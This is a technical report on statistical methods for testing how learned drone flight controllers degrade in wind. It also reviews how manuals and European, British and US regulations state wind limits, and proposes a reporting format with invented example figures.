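Testers can get an interval that accounts for the grouping by resampling whole groups. With five training runs of ten flights each, a computer draws five runs at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten flights from each run drawn. It calculates the failure rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the rates as the interval. For outdoor flights, the computer draws days instead of training runs.

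Suppose all seven crashes in a 50-flight test came from one of the five runs. Resampling the runs then gives an interval of 0 to 42 per cent, much wider than the exact binomial interval of 6 to 27 per cent. If the crashes were instead spread across the runs as 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, resampling gives 10 to 18 per cent. That interval is too narrow to trust because resampling works poorly with only five runs, so the tester should report the wider binomial interval.

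When no flight failed, resampling cannot estimate the uncertainty, because every resample also has a failure rate of zero. The tester can then count groups instead of flights. If five training runs each produced a policy that flew ten times without crashing, the exact interval for the share of future runs that would produce a policy that crashes in ten flights still extends to 52 per cent. If every flight used the same wind record or took place on the same day, there is only one group, and the data cannot show how much another record or day would change the result.

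The right grouping depends on the claim. A developer who says a training method produces robust policies has to test policies from several training runs. An operator who will fly one fixed network only needs to know how that network performs on different days.

### Why matched pairs need fewer flights

If two controllers fly in the same replayed winds, the tester can compare their results wind by wind. McNemar's test uses only the winds in which one controller succeeds and the other fails. If the controllers are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that fails in such a wind.

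Suppose a learned controller fails in 3 of 50 winds and a classical one fails in 10 of the same 50. If the tester treats the flights as unrelated, equally reliable controllers would show a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time. But if both controllers failed in two of the winds, the classical one failed alone in eight and the learned one alone in one. Equally reliable controllers would split those nine failures at least this unevenly only 4 per cent of the time, so the same failure counts give stronger evidence. If the controllers had never failed in the same wind, the split would be 10 to 3, and a split at least that uneven would occur 9 per cent of the time. Comparing the controllers wind by wind therefore helps only if they tend to fail in the same winds.

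Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, gives a formula for the number of pairs:

*N* = [1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²)]² / δ²

Here δ is the difference between the two failure rates, and *d* is the share of winds in which only one controller fails. The constants give a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that does not exist and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of δ. For failure rates of 4 and 10 per cent, the formula requires about 172 pairs of flights if *d* is 8 per cent, and 286 pairs if the two controllers' failures are unrelated.

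Paired flights also work for comparing tracking error. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, the learned controller had the smaller error in all 90 simulated episodes beyond its training range. If the episodes were independent, it would have the smaller error in at least 96 per cent of similar ones. This is strong evidence that the learned controller tracks better in that simulator, but it gives no upper limit on how often either controller would crash.

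### Stopping at a good moment and keeping the best run

Developers often stop testing when the results look convincing, or add flights when they don't. Both practices make false findings more likely, because they let a test end on a lucky streak but not on an unlucky one. If two controllers are equally good, checking for a significant difference ten times during a test instead of once at the end raises the chance of a false finding from 5 to about 19 per cent.

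In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) repeatedly applied Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, as simulated results came in. The test's rate of false findings rose above the limit they had set.

Restarting the count after each crash makes a false claim more likely to pass. Suppose a controller fails in 5 per cent of flights, and its developer tries to show that the rate is lower by completing 59 flights in a row without failure. A single attempt would succeed about 5 per cent of the time. If the developer puts each crash down to bad luck and starts again, the chance of succeeding within ten attempts is 39 per cent. If the report mentions only the last 59 flights, readers can't tell that there were earlier attempts.

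Choosing the best training run has a similar effect. If five policies each have a true failure rate of 10 per cent and each fly ten times, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one completes all ten flights without failing. A developer can reasonably choose that policy, but those ten flights no longer give a fair estimate of its failure rate. A fair estimate requires new flights in winds that were not used to choose the policy. The same caution applies to MonoRace's 88.4 per cent success rate if the team chose that network because of those 43 flights.

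### Tests that allow early stopping

Sequential tests let a tester check the results after every flight and stop once the evidence is strong enough. To keep the risk of a false finding below a chosen limit, they require stronger evidence than if the tester checked only once.

Snyder and Hancock's team developed a sequential test called STEP, which compares two policies using pass-or-fail results. The tester first sets the maximum number of trials and the acceptable risk of a false finding. STEP spreads that risk over the trials and calculates in advance which combinations of successes would end the test at each point. In one experiment, two policies for folding towels with a robot arm had success rates of 56 and 92 per cent. The team had planned 50 trials for each policy, but STEP needed 19. On another task, where the success rates were 59 and 68 per cent, STEP reached no decision after 100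 trials of each policy.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended early stopping to graded scores with a test called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence, *X*, that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of flights:

*X*_new = *X* · (1 + ξ(*r*_learned − *r*_baseline))

The scores *r* and the factor ξ lie between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how strongly each result counts. The tester can adjust ξ between pairs, using only the results of earlier pairs. If the learned controller is no better than the baseline, *X* does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop when *X* reaches 20 and conclude, with at most a 5 per cent risk of error, that the learned controller is better.

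With ξ fixed at 0.5 and flights scored pass or fail, each flight that only the learned controller completes multiplies *X* by 1.5, and each that only the baseline completes halves it. Testing can stop after eight wins for the learned controller with no losses, or ten wins with one loss.

Comparing controllers usually takes fewer flights with graded scores than with pass-or-fail results. For five robot-arm tasks, the original plan required 500 hardware trials. STEP would have needed 376 with pass-or-fail results, and N-SCORE 286 with partial credit. A drone tester could score each flight from 1 for perfect tracking down to 0 for a failure. But a controller that crashes more often in a few winds could still score higher overall by tracking more closely in most others, so the tester still has to report failures separately.

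Comparing several controllers also raises the risk of a false finding. Five controllers make ten pairs, and ten independent tests with a 5 per cent risk each would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false finding. The simplest remedy is to allow each pair a tenth of the 5 per cent risk, but this takes many more flights. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) passes a decided pair's unused share of the risk to the remaining pairs and directs new trials to the controllers that are hard to separate. It needed up to 50 per cent fewer hardware trials than other rigorous methods. It can also use simulator results to plan the order of testing, and an inaccurate simulator makes it slower but not less reliable.

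Sequential tests still require independent flights. Snyder and Badithela's team states that its guarantee depends on independent trials from the same distribution, and 30 flights in one afternoon's weather don't meet that condition. Finding that one controller is better than another also doesn't show that it is safe enough to fly.

### Published advice on trial counts

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) call on researchers to report the test conditions, use several measures, analyse results statistically and describe how failures happened. Abuelsamen notes that they also advise setting the success criteria before the trials and having the trials scored by someone who did not write the criteria, but that they give no minimum number of trials. A team at the Toyota Research Institute sets a minimum of 50 trials per task, policy and condition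 on real robots and 200 in simulation.

Abuelsamen recommends about 100 trials to report a single success rate to within 10 percentage points. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. It also warns that an inconclusive comparison does not show that two policies are equal.

Most of this advice comes from work on robot arms and hands, which fail often and can usually try again. An interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points is useful for a robot that succeeds half the time, but it is too wide to tell whether a drone flying over a road crashes once in ten flights or once in a thousand.

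### From a degradation curve to a site's failure rate

An operator wants to know how often flights will fail at a particular site. To get that rate from a degradation curve, multiply the failure rate in each wind bin by the share of flights that meet that wind, and add the results:

*P*_site = Σ *s*ᵢ · *p*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of the site's flights in bin *i* and *p*ᵢ is the failure rate in that bin. The table uses invented numbers for one controller at two sites, with 2,000 simulated flights in each bin. Wind speeds are means at the drone, and operators do not fly above 14 m/s.

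| Mean wind | Failures in 2,000 flights | Failure rate | Share of flights, sheltered site | Share of flights, coastal site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 m/s | 2 | 0.1% | 70% | 15% |
| 4–8 m/s | 4 | 0.2% | 25% | 35% |
| 8–12 m/s | 20 | 1% | 4.5% | 35% |
| 12–14 m/s | 160 | 8% | 0.5% | 15% |
| **Site failure rate** | | | **0.2%** | **1.6%** |

The same controller fails about once in 490 flights at the sheltered site and once in 61 on the coast. Over 1,200 flights a year, that means two or three failures at the sheltered site and about 20 on the coast. Nearly three-quarters of the coastal failures happen in the highest wind-speed bin. Lowering the coastal wind limit to 12 m/s would cancel 15 per cent of the flights and cut the failure rate of the rest to 0.5 per cent.

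Each bin's rate has its own interval. Cautiously using the upper 95 per cent limit in every bin raises the rate to 0.5 per cent at the sheltered site and 2.2 per cent at the coastal site. Most of the sheltered site's uncertainty comes from winds below 8 m/s, because nearly all its flights are in those winds. More tests in light wind would therefore improve the sheltered estimate most, while tests at 12 to 14 m/s would do the most for the coastal estimate.

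The shares have to describe the winds people will fly in. A yearly average that includes nights and storms gives the wrong weights for a crew that works in the daytime and cancels in bad weather. The calculation also assumes that a 10 m/s wind is equally difficult at both sites. If the coastal site has a cliff that sheds vortices, its failure rates have to come from tests in that kind of air.

### Past the strongest tested wind

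The curve in this example ends at 14 m/s. An analyst could fit a formula to it and read off a failure rate at 16 m/s, but the answer would depend mainly on the formula. The last two bins have midpoints of 10 and 13 m/s and failure rates of 1 and 8 per cent. A straight line through those two points gives a failure rate of 15 per cent at 16 m/s, while an exponential curve through them gives 64 per cent.

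More flights below 14 m/s would not settle which is right. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation between flights in the winds tested, not for a motor limit or an unstable response that begins in stronger wind. The change can be abrupt. On Huang's 27-gram drone, the geometric controller usually survived 8 m/s turbulence, but no controller could handle 12 m/s.

Physics can sometimes show that a drone must fail above a certain wind speed, as the force balance does for a drone at its lean limit, but not that a learned controller will succeed in every weaker wind.

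If some flights may meet wind beyond the tested range, the tester can still bound the site's failure rate by assuming first that none of those flights fails and then that all of them do. For example, suppose the wind rises above 14 m/s, the top of the tested range, during one coastal flight in 50. The site's failure rate could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.6 per cent, and only tests in stronger wind can narrow those bounds.

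## What operators are told about wind today

Most operators decide whether to fly by checking the maximum wind speed listed in the drone's manual. That figure often comes without the details they would need to compare it with a forecast, and they never see a degradation curve.

### Wind limits in two drone manuals

C-Astral's *Weather limitations*, a page from the drone maker's user manual, gives wind limits of "Max. 8 m/s" on the ground and "Max. 15 m/s" at flight altitude. C-Astral adds that these limits apply to steady winds, that gusts could reach 20 m/s when the wind averages 15 m/s, and that extremely gusty winds are unsuitable for flight.

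The page doesn't say at what height the ground limit applies. Suppose one operator reads 8 m/s on a handheld meter 2 metres up, and another reads 8 m/s in a forecast for 10 metres. A power law with an exponent of 1/7 predicts about 14 m/s at 100 metres for the first operator and about 11 m/s for the second. Both are within the ground limit, but the first has almost no margin left at flight altitude. The page doesn't give an averaging time either.

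The sentence about gusts may permit gusts of up to 20 m/s, or it may only describe what a 15 m/s wind is usually like. For a hovering multirotor, a 20 m/s gust causes 78 per cent more drag than a steady 15 m/s wind. An airport weather report may not show such gusts, because under international rules it includes gusts only if they exceed the mean wind speed by at least 10 knots (about 5 m/s). When the report gives 15 m/s and no gusts, the real gusts could still be close to 20 m/s.

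C-Astral does not explain how it found the limits. A limit of 15 m/s could be the strongest wind the company tested in, a value calculated from the aircraft's top speed, or the wind at which test flights began to fail, minus a safety margin. On the same page, C-Astral warns that cloud can affect the sensor data, but it gives no such warning about wind below the limit.

The manual for the BLK2FLY, a drone that carries a laser scanner, lists slow drift away from the desired location and collision as possible consequences of too much wind. The manual, hosted on ManualsLib, tells users to stay within the wind limits and to abort or postpone the flight if the drone becomes noticeably less stable.

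That advice depends on the operator seeing the problem. A learned controller that settles half a metre downwind of its target may hover there smoothly, and few people would notice the offset from 50 metres away. The manual also describes drift as a result of exceeding the limit, so a reader could assume the drone holds its position well in any weaker wind.

### The demonstrated crosswind of crewed aircraft

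Manuals for crewed aircraft give a similar figure, the maximum demonstrated crosswind. It is the strongest wind across the runway in which the maker has shown that the aircraft can take off and land safely. For large aeroplanes, American and European rules require a demonstration in a crosswind of at least 20 knots (10.3 m/s). The required minimum is higher for aircraft with a high stall speed, but it never exceeds 25 knots (12.9 m/s).

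The crosswind figure in an aircraft's manual depends partly on the weather during the test campaign. If the testers never find a crosswind above 27 knots, the manual may give 27 knots for an aircraft that could manage 35. The figure is evidence of what the aircraft can do, and it becomes a limit only if the maker, the authority or the airline declares it one. Some pilots treat it as a limit anyway, and others as guidance.

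Some manuals give a single wind limit without specifying whether it applies to the mean wind or the peak gust, so two pilots with the same manual and the same wind report can reach opposite decisions about whether to fly.

In March 2008, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 touched the runway with a wingtip while trying to land at Hamburg in a storm with reported gusts of up to 47 knots. The manual gave a demonstrated crosswind of 33 knots, gusting up to 38. German investigators found that the operating manuals did not define "demonstrated crosswind" and described it misleadingly.

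Drone makers could repeat this mistake by writing "tested to 12 m/s". One reader may take it as a promise that the drone is safe up to 12 m/s, another as a ban on flying above that, and a third as a record of the wind during one test.

Crewed aviation also has a practice worth copying. EASA's *CS 25.1581 General* requires makers of large aeroplanes to separate the approved parts of the flight manual from the unapproved parts and mark the difference clearly, so pilots can tell which information an authority has checked. C-Astral's page doesn't show whether a figure was tested or estimated.

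### How SORA handles wind limits

European and British operators need an authorisation from their aviation authority for drone flights above a certain risk. They can apply for one with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) adopts version 2.5 of SORA for the EU. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has its own adaptation.

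The operator first rates the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. The two ratings together determine the flight's specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I (lowest risk) to VI (highest). The SAIL determines how strictly the operation must meet each of 17 operational safety objectives (OSOs).

Each objective has a level of integrity and a level of assurance. The CAA's *UK Specific Operations Risk Assessment (UK SORA) methodology* (2024) defines integrity as how well a measure reduces risk, and assurance as how certain it is that the measure does so. A very cautious wind limit with no evidence behind it could have high integrity but would have low assurance, so the CAA would rate its robustness as low.

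In the EU, OSO 23 requires the maker to define the environmental conditions for safe flight, and the flight manual has to include them. The operator needs procedures for checking and recording the weather before and during each flight, and has to train the crew to assess it. EASA names airport observations and forecasts as sources for the check, although the airport may be many kilometres from the drone.

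The British version, the CAA's *OSO 23*, also requires a flight manual or equivalent document that defines the conditions, such as wind, rain and icing. The document must include any conditions the maker has provided. If the maker has provided none, the operator must define them. Separate objectives cover procedures and crew training.

OSO 24 concerns the aircraft and applies from SAIL III upwards. EASA expects the maker to design the drone to limit the effect of the conditions listed in the manual. From SAIL IV, it also expects the maker to follow accepted environmental standards. CAA's *OSO 24* requires a drone at SAIL III to "perform as intended" in those conditions. The table shows the evidence each authority expects for the two objectives.

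| SAIL | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | The maker declares that it has defined the conditions (OSO 23 only) | The operator declares compliance and provides evidence, which the CAA may assess (OSO 23 only) |
| III | The maker holds supporting evidence and signs a statement of compliance | The operator provides evidence or relies on a certificate for the drone's design |
| IV | EASA issues a design verification report to the maker | The operator provides evidence that the drone meets an accepted standard, and the CAA assesses it |
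| V–VI | EASA issues a type certificate to the maker | As for SAIL IV, with continuing CAA oversight of both objectives |

### Who holds the evidence

At SAIL III, a European operator may receive a wind limit and a signed declaration without seeing any test results. A manager at the drone company signs EASA's *Declaration form to MoC OSO#24* to declare that the company has identified the safe range of environmental conditions and reported it in the flight manual. The form also lists the flight test programme and results, but the company has to produce these only if the authority asks.

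According to Embention, a maker of drone autopilots, every company has to assess wind, temperature, pressure altitude, vibration and humidity. Companies can use laboratory, flight or ground tests. DJI offers operators a package of SAIL III declarations for its Dock 3 and Matrice 4D drones, which includes flight manual documentation and flight envelope protection.

In the UK, the operator has to provide the evidence. The CAA accepts evidence such as flight logs, technical data sheets, flight tests and design information. An operator who buys a drone with a learned controller is unlikely to have the training data or the results of failed tests, so they will depend on the maker. A SAIL Mark certificate for the design can replace the operator's own evidence, but for OSO 24 the operator must still show that the maker considered the conditions of the intended operation.

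This last requirement comes close to calling for a comparison between the training range and the operating range. But a maker can "consider" a gusty site without flying in gusts or training the controller for them.

Both authorities accept simulation as evidence if the maker or operator justifies the simulated environment. Neither objective requires the maker or operator to disclose whether the controller was trained in the same simulated wind, so a controller could pass in wind it was trained in.

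### What thousands of test hours can show

EASA also allows makers to demonstrate reliability by flying at least 30 hours without losing control for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. By the same arithmetic that applies to flights without a failure, these totals give 95 per cent confidence that the drone loses control less than once in 10, 100 and 1,000 hours respectively. EASA does not consider the method feasible from SAIL IV upwards, but the CAA allows it at SAIL IV for OSO 24.

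EASA requires the test flights to represent the operator's own flights and to include points at the operational limits, but it sets no minimum time at those limits. Suppose a maker flies 3,000 hours without losing control, with only 0.5 per cent of that time, or 15 hours, in wind close to the limit. On their own, those 15 hours show only that the drone loses control in such wind less than about once every five hours. The full 3,000 hours are good evidence for a site with similar weather, but weak evidence for a coastal site where the wind is often near the limit.

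An operator can also use its own flying hours to move to a higher SAIL. In EASA's example, an operator at SAIL II flies 3,000 hours without losing control and may then fly over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre instead of 500. All other operating conditions must stay the same, so hours flown in light wind cannot justify flying in stronger wind. That would require more tests or analysis by the maker.

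### Performance inside the limit

Neither OSO 23 nor OSO 24, in either version, requires makers to tell operators how accuracy or failure rates change as the wind approaches the limit. In its guidance, EASA tells makers to determine any limit that, if exceeded, would affect the drone's controllability, and gives maximum crosswind as an example. The maker of a drone that holds its position within 10 cm in a 4 m/s wind but only within 1 metre at 12 m/s could meet that requirement with one line in the manual reading "12 m/s".

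The British phrase "perform as intended" could cover accuracy. If the maker specifies that the drone will stay within 20 cm of its path, a 1-metre error in permitted wind would be a failure. But the CAA sets no accuracy figure, so if the maker doesn't specify one either, there is little basis for calling that error a failure.

Much of this follows from SORA's purpose, which is to prevent deaths among people not involved in the flight, with a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. EASA defines loss of control as a situation whose outcome depends heavily on luck or that no contingency procedure can handle. A drone that drifts 3 metres off course within a 50-metre-wide flight area has not lost control by this definition, so the error would not count in any of the 3,000-hour calculations.

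SORA also doesn't cover damage to critical infrastructure, and EASA recommends assessing that risk separately. An operator inspecting a bridge could therefore meet every SORA requirement and still not know how close to the bridge the drone can safely fly in a 10 m/s wind.

EASA could add such information through its guidance on flight manuals, which comes under another objective, OSO 8. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* describes a consultation on that guidance.

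### Wind tests and the US rule

Standard tests could make different drones' wind limits comparable, but an operator cannot learn from a standard's name how a drone performed. ISO 5110, published in 2023, sets out a method for testing the flight stability of multicopters in wind and rain. On its page *Means of compliance for the design of UAS operated in SAIL III*, EASA encourages makers to apply the "safe controllability" tests in EN 4709-001:2026, a European drone standard. These tests are optional additions to the SAIL III requirements.

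Stability, controllability and accuracy are separate properties. A drone may hover without swaying and respond to every command while staying 2 metres downwind of its target. An operator whose manual states only that the drone passed a wind test still needs to know the test wind, what the testers measured and how large an error they allowed.

The United States has not yet settled the duties of makers of drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA, the country's aviation regulator, proposed a rule for these flights, Part 108, in August 2025 and reopened it for comment in January 2026. Under the proposal, makers would declare that their drones meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, so what operators are told about wind may depend on those standards as much as on the rule.

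The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before its deadline (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the FAA publishes the text, nobody outside the government can tell what it will require manufacturers to state about wind.

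### Europe's proposed AI specifications

SORA treats a learned controller like any other part of the drone. In November 2025, EASA proposed requirements specific to AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to EASA's page for the proposal, the framework would first cover the aviation domains named in the EU's AI Act and could later extend to others.

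These specifications are still a draft, so drone makers don't have to follow them yet. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the general framework into the rules for individual aviation domains (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). By 10 September 2026, comments on the first proposal had closed, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

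In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says the framework behind the proposal would require applicants to declare an operational domain and provide evidence that the system works safely and reliably within it. This evidence would include robustness tests, and EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Development data would also have to be representative.

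For a drone, this would be a considerable improvement on a single wind limit. A maker who declares a domain of 0 to 12 m/s with strong turbulence would need evidence from turbulent wind at 12 m/s, and would find it hard to defend training data mostly from light, steady wind as representative. But EASA's summary gives no required failure rate or number of tests, so two makers could support the same domain with very different amounts of evidence.

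The framework also covers monitoring after the system enters service. EASA suggests asking how the applicant will detect and manage performance degradation and data drift, a gradual change in the inputs the system receives. Both questions suit a system that gets worse over months, but a learned controller can also fly badly in strong wind for years while flying well in calmer air. Monthly averages would hardly show this, so monitoring would have to compare performance at similar wind speeds.

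EASA expects users to receive the information they need to understand the system's function, limitations and assumptions, at a level suited to the situation. This is the closest the framework comes to requiring makers to disclose how performance degrades within the wind limit. If a controller's error grows tenfold before the wind reaches the stated maximum, an operator needs to know that to understand the controller's limitations. But EASA's summary does not list which performance figures the maker would have to provide.

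Makers of controllers trained by reinforcement learning may wait longest for settled specifications, because EASA's guidance first covered such controllers in the June 2026 draft.

### How far the AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU's AI Act is more specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness, and providers to declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy and robustness that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect either.

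If these articles applied directly to a high-risk flight controller, its maker would have to state the controller's accuracy in figures and disclose that strong or gusty wind reduces it. The maker would not necessarily have to publish a full degradation curve, because the articles do not specify how to report the effect of each circumstance.

But Articles 13 and 15 do not apply directly to aircraft. The Act puts civil aviation, including drones, in a group of products with their own safety laws. Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's provisions to high-risk AI in these products, and neither article is among them. Article 108 instead amends the EU's main aviation law so that the European Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes both articles, when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components.

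The first objective in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, is to respond to Chapter III, Section 2. The Commission has to consider that section's accuracy and information duties, but it does not have to copy them word for word. Their effect on drone makers will depend on the aviation rules that follow.

An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI. They now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). From August 2028, the maker of a lift with a high-risk AI safety component will have to tell its users how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. The maker of a drone with a learned flight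 controller will still have to do this only if aviation rules require it by then.

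## What a degradation report should contain

This section proposes a format for reporting how a learned flight controller degrades in wind. No regulator or standards body has set one. The proposal draws on the published wind tests, including their mistakes, and on documentation practice in electronics and machine learning. The report consists of one page for the person deciding whether to fly and a technical annex for anyone who needs to check that page.

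### Model cards as a starting point

Electronics makers publish datasheets that show how a component performs under different test conditions. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for trained models. In one or two pages, a model card states what the model is for and breaks down its test results by the conditions that affect them. Most of the examples concern groups of people, such as how well a system detects smiles on faces of different ages. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that the card's "factors" section also covers the effects of instruments and surroundings, so it can include wind without any change to the format.

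Model cards report combinations of conditions as well as each condition alone, so a drone's card would include results for a heavy load in strong wind. Results can vary even at a single wind speed. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* reports that in tests at 12 m/s, the learned controller improved on its baseline by 56 to 68 per cent, depending on the turbulence intensity.

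Mitchell and colleagues also ask developers to describe the training data in as much detail as the test data or, if they can't, to give at least the distribution of conditions in the training data. For a flight controller, that distribution is the share of training done at each wind speed and turbulence level. Developers can publish it without revealing the network or the reward function.

Another useful field lists out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea partly from warning labels on food and toys. Under the template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), developers also suggest a more suitable model for those uses. A drone maker could name another aircraft, or a classical flight mode that it has tested in the same conditions.

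Model cards often fall short of this. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 cards, found that their performance figures tend to be averages over the whole test set, which the format was supposed to prevent. Among the 100 most popular cards, about 89 per cent of the completed sections on limitations contained disclaimers such as "not intended for production". A drone maker could likewise fill a free-text box with "avoid strong wind". Each field in the proposed format therefore takes a number, a named condition or the words "not tested".

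### The operator's page

| Field | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Operating range, with the height and averaging time of the wind speed | Comparing a handheld reading at 2 metres with a limit for a ten-minute average at 10 metres |
| Uses that the figures do not cover | Applying results from open ground to a rooftop |
| Two or three wind bands, with the expected error and failure rate in each | Assuming that the drone flies as well at its limit as in calm air |
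| Definition of a failed flight | Reading "no failures" as accurate flying when the test allowed errors of 5 metres |
| Failure boundary, or "not found up to X" | Taking the strongest tested wind for the strongest safe wind |
| What to do on leaving a band | Carrying on because the drone still looks steady |

The figures for each wind band should come from the worst wind tested in it, not from an average over the band. The worst wind is usually the strongest, but the maker should check, since Huang's simulated racing drone crashed most often at 4 m/s. The maker should add a band only where the operator should do something different.

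The report should give failure rates as upper confidence limits, since the observed rate may be low by luck. The rates should also share a denominator, because most people can compare 6 in 1,000 with 18 in 1,000 more easily than 1 in 175 with 1 in 57.

The page below is for an invented delivery drone, and all its numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6 kg multirotor, software version 3.2, parcels up to 1 kg and 30 cm wide |
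| Operating range | Forecast wind up to 10 m/s (ten-minute average at a height of 10 m), flights up to 60 m high |
| Not covered | Rooftops, flight within 20 m of tall buildings, parcels on a line, icing |
| Failed flight | The drone strays more than 3 m from its path or does not complete the delivery |
| Failure boundary (50 failed flights in 1,000) | Reached at 12 m/s in simulation; not found up to 9 m/s in real flights |

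| Forecast wind | Usual error at drop-off | Error exceeded 1% of the time | Failed flights, at most | Smallest landing area | If the wind rises into this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m/s | 10 cm | 30 cm | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 m wide | – |
| 5–8 m/s | 25 cm | 60 cm | 6 in 1,000 | 1.5 m wide | Continue if the landing area is large enough |
| 8–10 m/s | 60 cm | 1.5 m | 18 in 1,000 | 3.3 m wide | Finish this delivery if the landing area is large enough, then decide again before the next one |
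| Above 10 m/s | – | – | – | – | Cancel the delivery and return, or land at the nearest approved site. Do not take off |

The failure figures come from 3,000 simulated flights at each wind speed. None failed at 5 m/s, 10 failed at 8 m/s and 40 failed at 10 m/s. Each figure is a one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate, rounded up. The report gives the smallest landing area so that the crew don't have to calculate it in the field. It is the width of the parcel plus twice the error that is exceeded 1 per cent of the time.

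### One forecast, two decisions

Suppose the forecast wind is 9 m/s and two companies each own this model of drone. One delivers groceries to gardens with at least 4 metres of clear lawn. A failed delivery costs it £30, and postponing a delivery costs £4 in discounts. At 18 failures per 1,000 flights, it loses an average of 54p per flight to failures. The lawns are large enough and flying is cheaper than postponing, so the grocer flies.

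The other company is a clinic that sends tissue samples to a laboratory with a landing pad 2.4 metres wide. Losing a sample costs £2,000, because the patient needs another procedure. Sending a van costs £25 more than sending the drone. The pad is too small for this wind band, and failures would cost £36 per flight on average, so the clinic sends the van. At 7 m/s the pad would be large enough and failures would cost at most £12 per flight, so the clinic would use the drone.

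Both companies fly if the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure is less than the cost of the alternative. This rule leaves out harm to people on the ground, which the flight authorisation has to cover separately. A single wind limit would have served one of the companies badly. Given only a limit of 10 m/s, the clinic would probably have flown, and a limit of 8 m/s would have grounded the grocer unnecessarily.

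In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) similarly suggest that probabilities in weather forecasts could help users with different tolerances for risk, but note that researchers disagree about how well non-experts understand them.

### The technical annex

The annex allows an engineer, an insurer or an authority to check the operator's page. The middle column below continues the invented example.

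| Field | Example entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Version 3.2, network weights fixed in flight | Applying old results to a retrained controller |
| Aircraft and payload | Tested empty and with a 1 kg box, battery at 100% and 30% | Applying results from an empty drone to a loaded one |
| Training range | 0–14 m/s at the drone, turbulence intensity 5–20%, no vortices | Mistaking success in familiar winds for success in new ones |
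| Test winds | 5, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 m/s at 10 m (up to 15.5 m/s at 60 m), turbulence intensity 10–20%, eddies of 5–50 m | Assuming that two tests labelled "10 m/s" were equally hard |
| Setting | Failure rates from simulation; errors checked outdoors in up to 9 m/s | Treating a simulated failure rate as one measured in flight |
| Number of flights | 3,000 simulated flights per wind; 150 outdoor flights over 25 days | Counting one afternoon's flights as independent evidence |
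| Intervals | At 8 m/s, 10 failures in 3,000 flights: 0.16–0.61% | Reading ten flights without a crash as proof that the drone does not crash |
| Baseline and its tuning | Geometric controller with an integral term, tuned automatically in the training winds for the same score | Crediting the learned controller with an advantage that comes from a badly tuned rival |
| Exclusions | Two outdoor flights that ended with a satellite receiver fault | Trusting an average that leaves out the worst flights |

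The training range needs more than one row, so the annex should list it alongside the operating range in a full table, like the earlier one for the inspection drone. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, used a table to describe the operating conditions of a collision-avoidance system in more detail than earlier descriptions had.

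In the example, a forecast of 10 m/s becomes about 13 m/s at 60 metres, which is within the training range. The tests at 11 and 12 m/s exceed that range at the same height. The annex should mark where its results pass the limit of the training range.

### What four wind studies report

The table below applies the annex's main fields to four published studies. These research papers were not written for operators, so an omission is not necessarily a fault. However, a buyer would have to ask for the missing information if a maker offered one of the papers as evidence.

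| Field | Huang | Tasim and Sun | O'Connell and colleagues | Habel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation | Simulation | Fan array, plus an outdoor test | Indoor flights in fan wind |
| Training range | Given, with two different upper limits | Given | Given | Given at the fan, not at the drone |
| Wind at the drone | Speed and turbulence given | Speed given for example flights only | Fan speed given, turbulence intensity omitted | One airspeed per course, different for each controller |
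| Amount of flying per result | 50 flights per learned result | 45 flights per wind speed within the training range | Six laps | Ten flights |
| Intervals | Standard error for crash rates | For the average improvement within the training range | Spread between laps only | Omitted |
| Failure rate | Given | Omitted | Omitted | Given |
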